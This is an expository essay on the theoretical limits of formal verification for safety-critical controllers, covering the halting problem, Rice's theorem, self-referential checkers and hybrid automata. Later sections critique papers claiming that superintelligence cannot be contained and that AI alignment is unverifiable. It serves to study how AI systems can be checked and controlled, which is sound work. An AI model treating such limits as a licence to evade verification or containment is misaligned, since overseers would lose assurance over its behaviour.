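# Limits of formal verification for safety-critical controllers: undecidability and self-reference

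## Programs, specifications and proofs: the terms needed

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checkable mathematics, that a computer program has a stated property. Engineers use it mainly where a software error could kill someone or destroy something expensive, as in aircraft and road vehicles. Two families of theorems limit it. Undecidability results, the best known being the halting problem, show that no algorithm can answer certain questions correctly for every program. Self-reference results, chiefly Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, restrict what a proof system can establish about its own proofs. These theorems leave open the possibility of proving software safe, and explaining why requires a few exact terms.

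### A heater with two requirements

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads sensors and sends commands to a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. It is safety-critical if a wrong command can injure people or do serious damage. Here the plant is a tank of liquid with an electric heater. A sensor reports the temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 127, and an operator can press a button to request heat. This is the whole controller:

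```
heater := off
waiting := no
repeat forever:
    t := sensor reading
    if the button is down: waiting := yes
    if t >= 90: heater := off
    else if waiting = yes: heater := on; waiting := no
```

Once on, the heater stays on until the reading reaches 90.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. The tank controller has two: "the heater is off whenever the reading is 90 or more", and "every request for heat is eventually answered". A request is answered when the controller switches the heater on. The first specification needs to be more precise, because just after the controller reads the sensor, `t` may be 91 while the heater is still on from the previous pass. We therefore take "whenever" to mean "at the end of every pass".

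The requirement about the reading is a safety property: something bad never happens. The requirement about requests is a liveness property: something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced both names, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out exact definitions. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops counts as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Then:

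- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

If one pass ends with a reading of 93 and the heater on, the heater's safety property has been violated, and no later pass can change that. A request that has waited an hour doesn't violate the requirement that every request eventually be answered, since the next pass may answer it. A deadline of, say, 600 passes turns this requirement into a safety property, because a log of 600 passes without an answer is enough to show a violation.

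Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S contain the runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain the runs that are in P or outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run in L. If a beginning can't be extended to a run in P, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L.

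### What a proof adds to a test

A tester runs the controller on chosen readings and watches the heater. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, however, that trying every input is a proof if there are finitely many of them.

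The heater shows the limits of this exception. Each pass has 256 possible inputs: 128 readings, each with the button up or down. With four possible starting combinations of `heater` and `waiting`, a single pass has 1,024 cases, which a laptop can test immediately. But ten passes have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible input sequences, which would take some 38 million years to test at a billion a second. The specification covers runs of every length, so verifying the program requires an argument that covers every input and every run.

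Proofs of safety properties usually use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. For the heater, the invariant is "if `t` is 90 or more, the heater is off".

1. At the start the heater is off, so the condition holds whatever `t` is.
2. Take any pass. If the new reading is 90 or more, the sixth line switches the heater off and nothing later in the pass switches it on. If the new reading is below 90, the condition demands nothing.
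3. So the condition holds at the end of every pass, by induction on the number of passes.

The invariant reduces a claim about infinitely many runs to a claim about one pass. The 1,024 tests would then work as well as the reasoning in step 2.

Step 2 in this example does not use the fact that the condition held before the pass, but for most invariants it must. Alan Turing's talk "Checking a large routine", dated 24 June 1949 in the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, dealt with a program that computes the factorial n! using only addition. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, redid the proof in the verification tool Why3 with the invariant u = r!, where r counts the passes so far. Each pass replaces u with the sum of r + 1 copies of u, then raises r by one. If u equals r! before the pass, the sum is (r + 1)!, so the invariant still holds afterwards. The program also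 stops, because n − r shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, observes that Turing's three-page paper already contained the main concepts of modern program verification.

The standard way to prove liveness also uses a shrinking quantity of that sort. Suppose that with the heater off the reading always drops below 90 within some fixed number K of passes. If the reading is below 90 when a request comes in, the last line of the program switches the heater on in the same pass. Otherwise `waiting` stays at yes and, by the invariant, the heater stays off. The number of passes left out of K goes down by one each time, so the reading must eventually drop below 90, and the heater then comes on.

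The safety proof used no facts about the tank, but the liveness proof needed K. If the tank is in a room at 95 degrees, the same program leaves a request waiting forever.

### Judging the judge

A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and tries to establish that the program meets the specification. It is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets the specification.

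Suppose a programmer types `t > 90` instead of `t >= 90`. The heater can then stay on at a reading of exactly 90, so a sound verifier must not approve this version for the safety property. Another programmer types `t > 89`, which is correct because the sensor reports whole degrees, so a complete verifier must approve it. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. Soundness matters more for a tank that can boil over, because rejecting a good program wastes an engineer's time, while approving a bad one may scald somebody.

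A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. One decidable question is whether a given program breaks the heater's safety property within its first million machine steps on a given recorded list of readings. One can answer it by running the program for that many steps and checking whether the property is broken.

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". One example is whether any list of readings makes a given program break its safety property. An algorithm can run the program on longer and longer lists for more and more steps. This search eventually finds a violation if there is one, but otherwise it runs forever without ever establishing that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such a procedure to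 a smoke alarm that is conclusive only when it rings.

If a question and its negation are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because we can alternate between steps of the two procedures until one returns yes.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. It is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop, but it is not decidable.

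Suppose somebody has written a decider `H`. Given the text of any program p and any input x, `H(p, x)` always finishes, returning "halts" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if it does not. Use `H` as a subroutine in a new program `Q`, which takes the text of a program p as its input:

```
Q(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

`Q` takes the prediction for p running on its own text and does the opposite. Now run `Q` on the text of `Q`.

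- If `H(Q, Q)` returns "halts", then `Q` loops forever on its own text, and `H` was wrong.
- If `H(Q, Q)` returns "runs forever", then `Q` stops, and `H` was wrong again.

`H` had to return one of the two, so no such `H` exists.

The argument is called diagonal because `Q` reverses every entry on the diagonal of a table. The table lists all programs down the side and their texts, in the same order, along the top, and each square records whether that program stops on that text. `Q`'s own row would therefore have to differ from every row in the table, including itself.

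Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the proof nor the word "halt" there. They trace the self-referential argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 book and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book. Strachey (1965) published a version a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He wrote that Turing had once told him a proof but that he had forgotten the details.

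In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) proved a result close to the undecidability of the halting problem. His machines are meant to print binary digits forever, and he called a machine circle-free if it does. Suppose a procedure could recognise the circle-free machines. Then one could build a machine M that goes through all machine descriptions in order, picks out the circle-free ones, and copies the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage finishes, so M is circle-free. But when M reaches its own description, it has to work out the digit it is already working out, so it never prints another. This contradiction shows that no such procedure exists. Turing used this to prove that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. Hamkins and Nenu regard that as almost the halting problem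 itself, since a programmer can always make a program print 0 just before it stops. They give Turing qualified credit for the halting problem result, which seems fair.

Only part of the halting problem is hard. A program stuck in a repeating loop returns to an earlier configuration, so an observer who records every configuration can detect the loop. Hamkins and Nenu attribute the difficulty to programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as a search for ever larger twin primes that has, unknown to anyone, passed the last pair. No procedure can confirm every case of a program running forever. If one could, we could decide halting by alternating its steps with those of the program itself and waiting for one of them to finish.

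Halting is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite, but deciding it can take a very large number of steps. After 2^m steps without outside input, a program with m bits of memory has either stopped or repeated a configuration, in which case it will never stop. The heater's three variables fit in 9 bits, which have 512 combinations. Two kilobytes of memory have 2^16,384 combinations, a 4,933-digit number. Pérez-Acle uses a time-limited variant of `Q` to show that any checker that is always right about such machines needs on the order of 2^m steps on some program.

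Rice's theorem, which comes next, extends the undecidability of halting to nearly every question about what a program does. The result therefore matters for controllers, even though they are supposed never to halt.

### Three questions that get run together

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a program can check whether a text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the false statement that a heater that never switches off is safe.

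With that, it is possible to separate three questions that arguments about verified software tend to blur.

No single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The proof above applies to any programming language in which programs can take other programs as input and run them without a limit on memory.

The heater program can be proved correct. The safety proof takes three numbered steps, and the liveness proof needs one assumption about the tank. Turing published the impossibility result in 1936 and the correctness proof for his factorial routine thirteen years later. The two results are consistent because the undecidability theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. A person can still write a controller with its proof in mind and discard any design that is hard to verify. The theorem itself has a machine-checked proof. Boyer and Moore (1982), in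 *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, led a theorem-proving program through a proof that no program decides halting, and the program checked the steps.

A proved statement may not be the one we care about. The heater's theorem concerns `t`, the number that came from the sensor. If the sensor sticks at 20, the theorem remains true even while the liquid boils. If the relay has welded shut, the heater stays on even when the variable `heater` is off. Better algorithms do not solve this problem, and it is unrelated to the halting problem. Alpern and Schneider met the same difficulty with their definitions of safety and liveness. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined.

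## Rice's theorem and what follows from it for a given program

The people who certify a controller want to know, for example, whether it ever sends a forbidden command and whether it answers every request. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer questions like these for all programs, just as no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written. For example, "returns n! for every n" is semantic, because two programs that give the same results on all inputs either both have the property or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

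### The proof, and why it doesn't cover a program's text

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Suppose an algorithm `D` decides a non-trivial semantic property A. Let `Idle` be a program that runs forever on every input and never returns anything, and suppose for now that `Idle` lacks A. Some program `G` has A, because A is non-trivial. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, write this:

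```
R(y):
    run p on x, and ignore the result
    run G on y, and return its result
```

1. Writing `R` only takes copying. Nobody has to run p.
2. If p stops on x, `R` reaches its second line and gives the same results as `G` on every y. So `R` has A.
3. If p runs forever on x, `R` never reaches its second line and behaves exactly like `Idle`. So `R` lacks A.

Applying `D` to the text of `R` therefore decides whether p stops on x, which no algorithm can do for every p and x. If `Idle` has A, the same argument works for the property "lacks A", which `D` also decides if we swap its two answers.

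Step 2 requires A to be a semantic property. The argument fails for a property such as "has at most 100 lines", which is not semantic. `G` may have 60 lines while `R`, which contains both `G` and p, has 300. `R` then lacks the property even though it behaves exactly like `G`. This property can be decided by counting lines.

Some properties of a program's text also guarantee something about its behaviour. If `heater := on` appears nowhere in a program, and the program has no other way to switch the heater on, it never heats. But a program that never heats may still contain that line in a branch it never reaches, so a checker that searches for the line is sound but incomplete. To measure how often such a checker rejects safe programs, Pérez-Acle applied the rule "no forbidden operation anywhere" to every possible machine with three, four or five states. The rule never accepted an unsafe machine,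 but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of the safe ones with five.

### Controllers never return a result

This form of Rice's theorem applies to programs that take an input and return a result. A controller, however, keeps reading sensors and sending commands. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version for such programs in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. Their robots repeatedly read the input ports, compute for at most a fixed number of instructions, and write to the output ports. One possible output is to do nothing. A run is now an infinite stream of inputs and outputs, and as before, a robot has a property if all its runs do. The heater controller fits this description.

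Their theorem covers properties that meet two conditions, which they call regular:

- A run that violates the property still violates it if we put a finite idle period in front.
- An endless idle run that violates the property still violates it if we put any finite activity in front.

Both heater requirements are regular, if idling means that the heater stays off. The requirement "The heater is on at some time during the first minute" is not regular, because a robot that idles forever violates it, but one that heats for a second and then idles forever satisfies it.

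For every regular and non-trivial property P, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot has P. The proof again starts from a program e that may or may not halt. All idle robots behave alike, so either all of them have P or none does.

- If idle robots satisfy P, take a robot N that violates it. Build a robot that idles while it simulates a few steps of e in each cycle, and that starts behaving like N if e ever halts.
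- If idle robots violate P, take a robot M that satisfies it. Build a robot that behaves like M while it simulates e in the background, and that goes idle for good if e ever halts.

In both cases, the new robot violates P exactly when e halts. The heater's safety property gives the first construction, a controller that behaves well until a hidden computation finishes, and the liveness property gives the second.

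Every cycle of these robots ends on time, but the hidden computation resumes in the next cycle, so it can run forever and may need ever more memory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore assume that the robots have universal processors, equivalent to Turing machines, or can pass the computation to an outside machine that returns the result. The heater controller, which has nine bits of variables, meets neither condition.

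They also considered a verifier that reads the program, feeds the robot inputs of its own choosing and watches it for a finite time. No such verifier is always right, even if it isn't an algorithm. The robot in this proof waits for the verdict and starts to violate P if the verdict is "yes". The proof requires a robot that can read the verdict, so the result hardly applies to a test bench whose results never reach the robot.

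Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that the results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. That conclusion is too strong, because a governor can block a forbidden command when the program sends it, without predicting from the program's text whether it will send one.

### Violations, compliance and what a search can confirm

Whether a program can violate a safety property is semi-decidable, as the search through lists of readings showed. Pérez-Acle's paper asks which other verdicts a search can confirm. In its setting a gatekeeper receives a program and has to decide from the code whether it may run, under one of three rules:

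- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program gets a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the sequence of values it publishes is the same for both.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request n, with no deadline.

A search can confirm every violation of the safety rule, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance with it. For confidentiality and response, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. The proofs need one small program for each verdict. Let M be any program, running on a fixed input.

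| Verdict to confirm | Program to judge | If M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | Run M. If it halts, perform the forbidden operation. | It does nothing, so the verdict is true. |
| It keeps the secret | Run M. If it halts, publish the secret bit. | It publishes nothing for either bit, so the verdict is true. |
| It leaks the secret | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If the bit is 1, run M, and publish 0 if it halts. | It publishes 0 for one bit and nothing for the other, so the verdict is true. |
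| It answers every request | On request n, run M for n steps. If M halts within them, loop forever. Otherwise answer 0. | It answers every request, so the verdict is true. |
| It leaves some request unanswered | On any request, run M. If it halts, answer 0. | It answers nothing, so the verdict is true. |

The verdict in each row is false if M halts. A procedure that confirmed every true verdict of one of these kinds would therefore also confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so, and no procedure can do that.

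Pérez-Acle also proved a general rule for conditions that depend only on a program's visible behaviour. A search can confirm such a condition exactly when every program that meets it shows this in some finite record of events, and a machine can list all the records that show it. A finite record can show that a program has performed the forbidden operation, since nothing the program does later undoes it. No finite record can show that a program never performs the operation, because the next step may be the forbidden one. Leaks can't be confirmed this way either, because if one run has published a value and the other hasn't, the second may only be slow.

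This last point assumes an observer who ignores timing. If the definition of confidentiality counted a difference in timing as a leak, the result could change. Pérez-Acle concludes from the rule that a requirement such as "publish a signed statement before acting" is easier to certify than one containing "never" or "always eventually", because the program complies by visibly doing something.

The paper also gives a short program whose safety is an open problem in mathematics. For n = 4, 6, 8 and so on, the program checks whether n is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it is not. The program is therefore safe if and only if every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no feasible test will show the program to be unsafe. Pérez-Acle ran tests of up to a million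 steps, and the program passed them all. A companion program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

### Programs that run their own checker

A checker can also fail on a program that somebody builds from the checker itself. Let `V` be a sound verifier that approves a program only when it finds a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that it can check. By a standard construction, a program can work with a copy of its own text. So we can write:

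```
q:
    search for a certificate on which V approves q
    if the search finds one: perform the forbidden operation
```

If `V` ever approved `q`, `q` would perform the forbidden operation and `V` would be unsound. Since `V` is sound, it never approves `q`, the search goes on forever, and `q` is safe. `V` therefore fails to approve a safe program not much longer than `V` itself. Pérez-Acle built `q` for four simple sound checkers, with texts of 64 to 409 characters. Each `q` consisted of the checker's text plus roughly 940 characters. None of the checkers approved its `q`, and no `q` performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

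We have just proved `q` safe, assuming `V` is sound. We could add `q` to the programs that `V` approves, and the enlarged verifier would still be sound, but it would fail to approve another safe program, constructed from it as `q` was from `V`.

Rice's theorem also rules out a randomized checker that decides a nontrivial property of program behavior with probability at least 2/3 of being right on every program. Given such a checker, a deterministic procedure could simulate it on all coin-flip sequences of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, adding up the share that leads to each answer. The share for the right answer would eventually exceed one half and the share for the wrong answer never would, so the procedure would decide the property, contradicting the theorem.

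If the rule covers only the first T steps, every question above is decidable. Checking safety takes one run of the program for T steps, confidentiality takes two such runs, and response takes one for each request in some fixed finite set.

A cleverer checker might hope to be faster by reading the text, but none can be both always right and always fast. Let `D` be a checker that is always right about the first T steps, and consider:

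```
d:
    verdict := D(d, T)
    if verdict = "safe": perform the forbidden operation
    otherwise: stop
```

If `D` returns "safe" early, `d` performs the forbidden operation within T steps, so `D` is wrong. If `D` returns "unsafe" early, `d` stops harmlessly, and `D` is wrong again. `D` can be right only if it returns its verdict too late for `d` to act on it within T steps. `D` therefore needs about T steps on `d`, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The text of `d` is short even for an enormous T, because only the written number T grows.

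Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated a program for the full T steps was right about its own `d` every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong at every limit. They included a checker that simulated T/2 steps, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, one that flipped a coin and one that always returned "no". Against the T/2 checker, `d` performed the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3.

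A check before execution that always gives a correct answer therefore can't, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in a sandbox for T steps. A check that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The bound doesn't apply to average running times or to sound checkers that may give no answer.

Pérez-Acle's bound of about 2^m steps for programs with m bits of memory comes from setting T = 2^m, the number of states that m bits allow. The bound is right for a checker that has to judge the first 2^m steps of every program, including programs big enough to run the checker. It doesn't follow for a checker that only judges programs with m bits of memory, since `d` has to hold a running copy of `D` and may not fit in m bits. A proof that every checker of this second kind needs exponential time would show that P differs from PSPACE, meaning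 that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct for programs with m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, where c depends on the length of the checker's text. This limit matters little for a microcontroller, because engineers check its program on a much larger computer and the program has no room for a copy of their tools.

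### How often random programs cause trouble

All these constructions are deliberate. To see how often the difficulty arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with a few registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status the methods could not settle. About 1.6% of the rest were unsafe.

A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. In a separate run through all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, every unsafe program misbehaved by step 6.

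Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs failed the confidentiality test, depending on program length, and this share stayed the same however long the test ran. These programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other, and the test counted this as a leak.

The experiment does not show that 128 steps are enough for a controller, because engineered programs differ from random ones. A random program of 24 instructions rarely contains a long count that leads to something new, but engineers write such counts routinely. In another of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program counts down from a number d and then acts at step 2d + 3, so whoever chooses d also determines which tests will miss the action. This can also happen unintentionally. A controller that counts hundredths of a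 second in a signed 32-bit variable overflows after 248 days, and a week on a test bench will not show what happens then. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about deployed software and notes that drawing programs differently would give different rates. The experiment does support the conclusion that hard cases are rare among random programs and easy to make on purpose.

### "No algorithm judges all programs" and "nobody can verify this one"

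Arguments from Rice's theorem to a particular system often reverse two quantifiers. Compare:

- For every algorithm, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a program that every algorithm fails to judge correctly.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. For any single program, however, some algorithm gives the right answer, because undecidability applies only to infinite sets of programs. Even for the Goldbach program, which is unsafe only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, either the algorithm that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. Nobody knows which, because the conjecture is unsolved.

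Somebody who has to certify a controller needs a reason to believe the answer, so a lucky guess is no use to them. But they can also choose the program, and discard any version that is hard to verify. `q`, `d` and the Goldbach program are no obstacle, because nobody needs those programs to heat a tank. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen draw this conclusion from their own theorem, and call for methods that make a system correct by construction.

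Pérez-Acle states the point in terms of which programs a gatekeeper must admit. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs the gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper needs a decidable set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P. If O is all of P, no such A exists. If O is one finished controller with a proof, A can be just that controller. Many cases lie between these two, and the usual methods for restricting programs and analysing their text work there.

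The pessimistic reading has some basis where this freedom of choice is missing. The operator of a service that runs strangers' code can't expect them all to write programs that are easy to verify, and one of them may write `d`. A trained system comes without a proof, so somebody has to find one afterwards or do without. Even then, Rice's theorem only removes the assurance that a general method will work, and the particular system may still be verifiable.

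Some papers that use these theorems to argue against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, acknowledge limits on what the theorems show. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites undecidability as a reason to give up on general guarantees, but adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem only to architectures that can simulate any computation. Agarwal places deployed language models outside the theorem because they have a fixed limit on the text they can take in and compute with finite precision. For these models, the paper relies instead on the result that verifying properties of common neural networks is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

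### Applying the theorem to advanced AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether an algorithm could prevent a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, from ever doing harm. Their argument centres on a program that runs an arbitrary program M and then does something harmful. This program does harm if and only if M halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the halting problem.

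That much is correct, and it is a special case of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues then conclude that total containment is impossible by assuming that the superintelligence contains a program that includes every program a universal machine can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating all of those programs on such input.

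The assumption doesn't support the conclusion. A system can include a universal machine and still have a safety property that is easy to prove. Here is a heater controller that takes advice from an arbitrary program `U`:

```
repeat forever:
    t := sensor reading
    run U for 1,000 more steps; advice := its latest output
    if t >= 90: heater := off
    else: heater := advice
```

If `U` has no other access to the heater, the heater is still off at the end of every pass with a reading of 90 or more. This holds for any program `U`, including one that runs all other programs in turn. The proof is the same one-pass argument as for the original controller, and it doesn't simulate `U`. However, the liveness property, that the controller eventually answers every request, depends on `U` and is undecidable for arbitrary `U`.

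Unlike a heater setting, harm can't be blocked by a single line of code. This is the stronger part of the case for pessimism, but the difficulty is in defining harm and predicting what an action will do in the world, and it would remain even if halting were decidable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, appeared soon after the original paper and makes the more general point that the paper's argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of future systems.

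In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also start from Rice's theorem. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that infinitely many aligned systems can be built from a finite set of operations that have been proven aligned. They conclude that alignment should be built into the architecture rather than added to an arbitrary model afterwards. They also want a halting constraint, which guarantees that the model always reaches a final state after finitely many steps.

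The first part depends on what it means for an operation to be aligned. "Switch the heater on if the reading is below 90" is harmless alone, and so is "ignore the sensor for ten passes" while the heater is off. But running the first and then the second can leave the heater on at 95 degrees. Operations can be combined safely if each preserves the same invariant from every state in which it holds, and "ignore the sensor" doesn't do that when the heater is on. If "aligned" means preserving such an invariant, Melo and colleagues are recommending the standard method for proving safety properties. We know the invariant for a heater, but nobody has written one down for "acts in accordance with human values".

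Pérez-Acle gives a family of programs that always halt but whose correctness is still undecidable. On input n, each one runs a fixed program M for n steps, returns 1 if M has halted by then, and returns 0 otherwise. It returns 0 on every input if and only if M never halts, which is undecidable in general. To make correctness decidable, one also needs a finite set of inputs. Pérez-Acle describes the systems that Melo and colleagues study as having inputs of fixed length. For such systems, one can in principle try every case.

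A controller isn't supposed to halt, so the natural counterpart of requiring a program to halt is requiring every pass of the controller to finish. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots already meet this requirement, since each cycle has a fixed limit on instructions, but their properties are still undecidable. The question becomes decidable for a controller when its memory is limited and its sensor readings come from a finite set of values.

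Gumbau Mezquita denies that restricting verification to finite systems avoids undecidability. The static part of the argument, which concerns systems that don't modify themselves, divides all verification into two cases. Rice's theorem is the obstacle over unlimited inputs, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 is the obstacle over finite systems. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures. A structure is a collection of elements with named relations between them, and it can represent the memory and time steps of a computer. First-order sentences are statements built from those relations with "and", "or", "not", "for all x" and "for some x", where x ranges over the elements of a structure.

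The proof is one more reduction from halting. For a given machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete halting run of M:

1. The elements form a finite line, which serves both to number the time steps and to number the cells of the tape.
2. At time zero the tape, the position of the head and the state are those with which M starts.
3. Each later moment follows from the one before by the rules of M.
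4. At some moment M is in its halting state.

If M halts, the sentence is true in some large enough finite structure. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore identify every machine that runs forever.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines makes each machine checkable but still doesn't allow a guarantee covering every possible finite configuration. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite structure is safe, but argues that this is of little use for general AI because a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of the other configurations. That claim about self-modification needs a separate argument. For a controller whose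 program stays the same after delivery, the relevant case is the single fixed structure, which exhaustive search can check.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, too, rules out only a method that works for all sentences. A particular sentence may still have a proof that covers every finite structure at once. For example, the heater's three-line safety proof doesn't use the fact that readings stop at 127. It holds for a sensor with any finite maximum reading, so it certifies infinitely many finite machines.

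For a single finite system, the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check it. Gumbau Mezquita points out that this problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He compares it to chess, which has finitely many positions, around 10⁴⁴ by the paper's estimate. Some procedure would find the right move in each, but no computer could work through them all.

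## Controllers coupled to a physical process

Exhaustive search can in principle settle any question about the heater controller alone, because its variables have only 512 combinations. But the liveness proof also needed the tank's reading to drop below 90 within K passes when the heater is off. To check a claim like that, a verifier has to treat the controller and the plant as one system, and the usual models describe a plant's state with real numbers.

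A real number has infinitely many digits, so in such a model a single temperature can hold an unlimited amount of information. For example, the value 2⁻ⁿ can represent the count n. Halving the value adds one to the count, doubling it subtracts one, and the value always stays between 0 and 1. A controller with nine bits of memory can therefore take part in an arbitrarily long computation if the plant stores the intermediate results.

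### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a model whose state consists of one of finitely many discrete modes and the values of some real variables. Each mode has a rule for how the variables change continuously over time and a range of permitted values. Jumps between modes take no time. A jump can occur only when a condition called its guard holds, and it may reset some of the variables.

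A thermostat for the tank needs two modes and one variable, the temperature x:

| Mode | Motion | Permitted values | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | x rises by 1 to 3 degrees a minute | x ≤ 90 | to Off when x = 90 |
| Off | x falls by 2 to 4 degrees a minute | x ≥ 80 | to On when x = 80 |

The permitted values force the jumps. At 90 degrees the temperature can't rise any further in mode On, so the automaton has to switch.

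The reachability problem is to determine whether a system that starts in one given set of states can ever enter another. If the thermostat starts at 85 degrees, x can never reach 95, because "x is between 80 and 90" is an invariant.

### Where decidability ends

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first presented in 1995) shows that reachability is PSPACE-complete, and therefore decidable with polynomial memory, for initialized rectangular automata. It also shows that reachability becomes undecidable under several slight extensions of this class.

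An automaton is rectangular if every condition in it confines each variable separately to an interval with rational endpoints. This applies to starting values, permitted values, guards, resets and rates of change. For example, a condition can specify that a temperature rises by 1 to 3 degrees a minute, but not that it cools at a rate proportional to its difference from room temperature. A guard also cannot compare two temperatures.

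An automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's range of rates also resets the variable to a value that doesn't depend on its old one. The thermostat changes the rates of x at 90 degrees, so it must reset x there. Resetting x to 90, its current value, satisfies the rule. A less exact thermostat, which may switch off anywhere between 90 and 92, is harder to model this way. The reset would have to allow any new value in that interval, so x could change instantly from 90.5 to 91.8. But the altered model still has all the runs of the original, so if x never reaches 95 in the altered model, it never does in the original.

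Henzinger and colleagues prove decidability by translating the automaton into one that uses only clocks, which always advance at rate 1. They replace each variable with two others that track its lowest and highest possible values, then rescale these into clocks. An automaton with n variables becomes one with 2n + 1 clocks. After scaling, the guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. Two states in the same mode then have the same possible futures if their clocks agree in their whole parts, in which clocks have whole-number values, and in the order of their fractional parts. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it exceeds the largest number in any guard, so there are finitely many cases to search.

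The undecidability proofs use a two-counter machine, a numbered list of instructions that work on two counters. Each counter holds a natural number of any size.

- INC(i) adds one to counter i.
- DEC(i) subtracts one from counter i, or leaves it at 0.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0.
- STOP ends the run.

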